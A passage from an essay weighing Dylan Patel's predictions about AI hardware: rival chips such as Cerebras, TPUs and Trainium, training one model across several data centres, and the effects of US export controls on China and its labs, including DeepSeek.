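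A chip takes about four years to design, so its makers have to guess what models will look like by then. This was also why Patel doubted AMD and Intel. Their new chips would beat the H100 on paper, but AMD's cost more than twice as much to make, and Nvidia would soon release something three or four times as good. He advised buyers to stay with GPUs or TPUs unless they were very good at low-level programming and had a very good deal.

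He was right about Graphcore and Intel. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in, and Intel missed even its modest sales target for its Gaudi chips that year. AMD did better, selling more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024 after forecasting $2 billion for its new MI300X. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips over several years. But his warning about paper specifications still applied, because the MI300 series reached only 50% to 70% of its rated speed in tests by Patel and colleagues.

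Cerebras is the company he most underestimated. 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts that almost nobody wanted its chips while the industry focused on training. Then AI agents spread, developers began to pay for speed, and OpenAI signed a contract for over $10 billion. Cerebras went public in May 2026 and was briefly worth $60 billion. Its current chip has only 44 gigabytes of SRAM, but reads it at 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. Nvidia also saw the demand and licensed the technology of Groq, another maker of SRAM chips, in December 2025.

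Cerebras reported third-quarter revenue of $230.9 million by its own adjusted measure, up 70% from a year earlier, but was still losing money (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). It had a $26 billion order backlog, much of it from OpenAI.

By 2026 Patel called Cerebras "really innovative" and said his own staff used fast modes almost exclusively. But his old objection still applied, because people want speed most from the best models, which are also the largest. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone of a model with 10 trillion parameters would fill more than 220 of Cerebras's wafers.

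Cerebras now also works with GPUs. *Cerebras电话会*, 杨's Chinese account of the company's August 2026 earnings call, describes a system in which GPUs process the user's prompt and Cerebras chips generate the answer. The split follows from the arithmetic above, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate the tokens of an answer one at a time. Cerebras said that combining its chips with AMD's would increase throughput fivefold without slowing the answers.

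Google's TPU, which Patel had recommended, became the most successful rival to Nvidia's chips. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. They also estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because Nvidia invested in OpenAI to keep its business. The threat of switching worked much as Patel had expected in 2023, when he said that Microsoft should buy some AMD chips just to put "the fear of God" into Jensen Huang.

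Patel was too sceptical about Amazon's chips. In 2023 he found it hard to imagine a leading lab moving to anything but GPUs and TPUs, because its engineers would have to maintain separate code for each chip. By 2026 Anthropic was serving much of its output on Amazon's Trainium, and AI models were writing a good deal of this chip-specific code.

In the Sequoia interview, Patel argues that the best chip depends on the model. DeepSeek designed parts of its V3 model to suit the H100's generation, and TPUs run it badly, though they are excellent for Google's own models. He says that separate twofold gains in the model, the software and the chip would combine into an eightfold gain, but that a lab designing all three together can get a hundredfold gain. He gives no measurement for the hundredfold figure, but his firm has better evidence. It found that DeepSeek's models ran about 30 times as efficiently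 on Blackwell as on the previous generation, although arithmetic and bandwidth per chip had each only a little more than doubled at equal precision. Lower precision, faster links between chips and better software must account for most of the rest.

This is another reason not to judge a lab by its chip count. It also makes specialised chips risky. According to Patel, even the labs don't know what their models will look like in a year.

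### Spreading one training run over many sites

Patel believed large training runs had to happen in one building or campus, so the power and chips available at a single site limited the size of the model. When the hosts asked at the end of the podcast what he would ask a genie that could answer anything, he wanted to know how to train one model across several data centres with slow connections between them.

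The usual way to divide the work is to put a copy of the model at each site and give each copy a share of the batch. After every batch, the sites pool their proposed adjustments to the parameters and update every copy. To do this, they have to exchange as much data as the model contains while all the chips wait. OpenAI calls this kind of training a "failure amplifier" because one broken link can hold up the whole job.

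Google had already trained a model across several data centres when the episode came out. It announced the model, Gemini Ultra, less than three weeks later. Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, told DCD that the run used multiple sites but would not say how many. The Gemini report, in a passage that HackerNoon reproduces, says that Google's network was fast enough for the usual training method. The sites may have been close together, but Nvidia later tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes connecting the company's sites in those two places so that they can work on a single job.

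Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run for a model of 72 trillion parameters, spread over 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern US and linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange results. A signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance is not an obstacle. The volume of data is a bigger problem, because the network would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It still expected companies to prefer one big campus where they could get the power, since many sites mean more permits and more things that can break.

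Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method needs much less bandwidth because each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results. Quality falls a little, and falls further as sites are added. Epoch estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version in which sites don't have to wait for each other. Douillard's team used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. This is very close to what Patel asked the genie for, though the 12-billion-parameter model is a small fraction of the size of a leading model.

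He had also hoped to add "256 GPUs in this little data center here" to a big cluster elsewhere. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect have trained models on scattered machines over the internet, but Epoch AI found that by late 2025 their largest runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. The scale of such runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch thought the remaining technical problems could be solved but doubted that these groups could collect enough chips to catch up this decade.

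So far, the answer to Patel's question has mostly helped the GPU-rich, who own many large sites and can afford the fibre between them. It also does little to weaken the case for regulating a few large chip owners, since ten linked campuses are almost as easy to find as one. Training over the internet would be harder to regulate because, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes, it has no central point of control.

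## Chip controls on China and the labs that work under them

Patel thought the US and China could each shut down the other's chip industry, though he said the US "won't". He called the idea of rebuilding the supply chain in America within a few years "absurd".

### Who can cut off whom

His argument rests on small monopolies that few people have heard of. He said that one Austrian company makes a tool needed for every chip below 7 nanometres, and that another makes a tool that every chip from 2 nanometres on would need. He didn't name them, but his descriptions fit IMS Nanofabrication, whose machines write the masks, and EV Group, which makes equipment for bonding wafers together. Three or four Japanese chemical companies, including TOK and Shin-Etsu, are in a similar position. A country that built all its own factories would still depend on these companies.

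Patel has mostly been right about TSMC's factory in Arizona. It began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of Blackwell chips made there. But the wafer had to go to Taiwan for packaging, as Patel had said it would. Amkor, which is building a packaging plant nearby, planned to start production in 2028.

China has since shown that it can do damage too. American Affairs describes how Beijing answered US controls by restricting exports of critical minerals, some of them essential for chips. In October 2025 it went much further with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. Under the new rules, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Within weeks Trump and Xi had met, China had suspended the rules for a year, and the US had suspended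 a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Washington made that concession rather than test whether China could shut down the American industry completely.

Patel also told the hosts that many people expected China to invade Taiwan in April or September of 2026 or 2027, when conditions would be best, though he did not make that forecast himself. Both 2026 dates have passed without an invasion, and *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump left for Asia in November expecting his third meeting of the year with Xi, but this is weak evidence about 2027. An invasion would probably stop the factories that supply Nvidia, Google and AMD all at once, and the GPU-rich would have to rely on the chips they already owned.

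### Why Patel thought the controls were failing

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, two months before the podcast, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023) that it was "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing.

Part of their case was that the test was badly designed. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits at once. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Most AI chips do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so their TPP is the same at either length. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

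Nvidia therefore slowed only the connections. The resulting chip, the H800, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. It was still legal because it exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Patel and his co-authors pointed out that a chip with ten times the H100's arithmetic speed would also have been legal, as long as its connections stayed under 600 gigabytes a second. They thought the slower connections hardly mattered, because even the largest clusters of H100s used only 50 gigabytes a second per chip between servers.

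The other part of their case was about manufacturing. Huawei had just released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC could not buy EUV machines, so it used an older kind of ASML machine that the controls still allowed, and printed the finest layers in several steps. Patel and colleagues calculated that 15 such machines, each printing 165 layers an hour, could support 30,000 wafers a month. The arithmetic holds if the machines never stop, since they would then print about 1.8 million layers a month and each wafer needs about 60. Even if half the dies failed, 30,000 wafers a month would yield over 10 million H100-sized processors a year.

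They predicted that Chinese firms would train models better than GPT-4 in 2024, and said this was "not even a question". DeepSeek did so in the last week of the year. They also expected China to have over a million Nvidia chips at least as good as an A100 by the end of 2024. By Epoch AI's estimates, the count was roughly right, but most of those chips were H20s, which do arithmetic less than half as fast as an A100, though they read memory about twice as fast.

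The essay ends with 20 possible restrictions, from photoresist to design software, that the authors said could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks", though they said they weren't advocating any particular one. The list doesn't include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which turned out to be one of the most important things to restrict. The US had restricted it by September 2025, when SemiAnalysis expected that Huawei could make millions of chips that year but would run short of HBM in 2026.

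### From the H800 to the H200

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by dropping the limit on connections, so the H800's TPP was now enough to block it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials also worried that Chinese companies would link up many weaker chips, so they added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. A data centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 now needed a full licence if its density reached 5.92. Less dense chips could need an expedited licence.

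In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) called the chip rules "incredibly strict" and concluded that Nvidia could not design another chip for China. They wrote that Nvidia would have to go back to something like the V100 from 2017, and that it couldn't add blank silicon to lower the density because the rules accounted for that.

Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) had to take this back in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, admitting they were surprised that Nvidia had found a way around the rules with the H20. Wccftech lists the chip's speed as 296 teraflops, but that figure relies on skipping zeros, a shortcut the rules don't count. Without it the H20 does 148, and 148 × 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the expedited licence started for a chip of its density. Nvidia kept the density down to 2.9 by using the H100's full-sized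 die with most of its arithmetic disabled, much like adding blank silicon.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | Under the 2023 limits |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licence from January 2026 |

Patel and his co-authors were right about the arithmetic, since 148 teraflops is only a little more than a V100 can do. But the rules set no limit on memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving. The H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than an H100, which fits their estimate that it would be over 20% faster at running language models. The 2023 rules therefore did much more to restrict training than serving.

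Policy has changed direction several times since. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December it announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the proceeds (JD Supra). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It made chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the old limit, eligible for case-by-case review and added a memory bandwidth cap of 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the US, and an American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.

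Few chips arrived at first, largely because Beijing didn't want them. Xiong writes in *The Chip Paradox* that China's industry ministry required buyers to explain why a domestic chip wouldn't do. In July a US official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

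Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. The announcement came on 17 November, days after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive. He resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

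In the same week, the US moved against the renting of chips in other countries, which lets Chinese companies get round the controls without smuggling. The 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips for their own data centres abroad without a licence, but they could still rent the chips from somebody else. CSET pointed this out at the time and expected the government to deal with it within a year or so, but it took three years. Tang reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and requires additional licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

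### What DeepSeek had

DeepSeek is the best-known test of whether a lab can reach the frontier without many chips. It belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and its V3 model of December 2024 was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek says in its technical report that the final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s. It used 2,048 of these chips, so the run lasted a little under two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the run would cost $5.6 million.

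Many people took that for the cost of building DeepSeek's models, though the report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. In *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and put total server spending at about $1.6 billion. On that estimate, the V3 run used about 4% of the hardware. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the GPU count, which SemiAnalysis inferred from outside, but even half as many would put the company among Patel's GPU-rich.

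DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally for about a year. V3 is therefore good evidence that Patel was right about the 2022 rules, but it doesn't show that the 2023 rules failed.

Patel was less right that the H800's slow connections made no difference. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, and wrote low-level code to keep data moving while the others calculated. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen traces this kind of skill to the trading firm High-Flyer, because such firms often run their own data centres and do a lot of unorthodox engineering to make them faster. DeepSeek therefore already had engineers who could work around the slow connections, but without the chip restrictions it would have had less reason to assign them to that work.

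### Months behind, with a twentieth of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that China had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone used more. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and rented foreign ones, both of which matter, and it undercounts the H20, whose strength is its memory. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly abroad, but gives no evidence.

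China also hasn't concentrated the chips it has. Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors* describes an earlier SemiAnalysis report, which found that China had enough chips for the world's largest training cluster, but they belonged to many companies. In November 2026 Epoch AI studied Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, and estimated that it had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

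Chinese labs have much less compute, but the best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the best public American models by months rather than years. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) shows Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing lab Moonshot, leading the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The full gap is larger, because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

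This counts against Patel's argument, but less than it seems to. Following takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower knows which methods worked and can read much of the research. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. This gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's chips without owning them, though only while it remains behind. A single lab also needs only enough chips for its own training runs, even if its country has a small share of the total.

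The best evidence that the controls hold these labs back comes from the labs themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. A chip shortage also hurts a lab more as it succeeds, because the same chips have to train the next model, run experiments and serve more users. On this view, the way to judge the controls is to compare what DeepSeek or Moonshot built with what they would have built with as many chips as OpenAI. Their efficiency strengthens the case, because they would have got more out of every extra chip. American labs can also copy the methods DeepSeek publishes and use them on far larger clusters.

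The opposite case is mostly about who buys Chinese chips. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but Alibaba and Tencent preferred Nvidia's products, and Huawei had few large customers for its Ascend AI chips. The controls gave those companies a reason to switch, and gave Huawei the users it needed to improve its hardware and software. Xiong concludes that the controls "produced precisely the opposite of their intended effect". Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s fits this argument well, as does DeepSeek's statement in December 2026, reported by TechNode, that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But DeepSeek was describing running a smaller model, and training a leading model on Ascend chips would be much stronger evidence.

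Both effects are probably real, but the shortage hurts Chinese labs now, while a domestic industry takes many years to catch up. Horinger suggests it is still far behind.

Patel's view has moved in this direction. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) argues that compute is the only major ingredient of powerful AI that the US can stop from spreading, and that the US has to keep its lead. He and his co-authors still thought Chinese firms were evading the rules, so his complaint was about enforcement. He qualified this view on Lex Fridman's podcast in February 2025, saying that if AI doesn't change society a great deal within five or ten years, the controls guarantee that China wins in the long run, because they push it to build everything itself.

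Patel had given Latent Space a related reason for doubt. Morris Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan after the American company Texas Instruments passed him over for chief executive. swyx wondered what would have happened if the US had kept him, and Patel thought chips everywhere would be worse, because technology improves faster when more people in more countries work on it. If he is right, the controls also slow progress outside China. Somebody who mainly wants the US to stay ahead over the next few years may accept that. But the US took three years to act on rented chips, and a delay that long uses up much of the time in which the controls are supposed to help.
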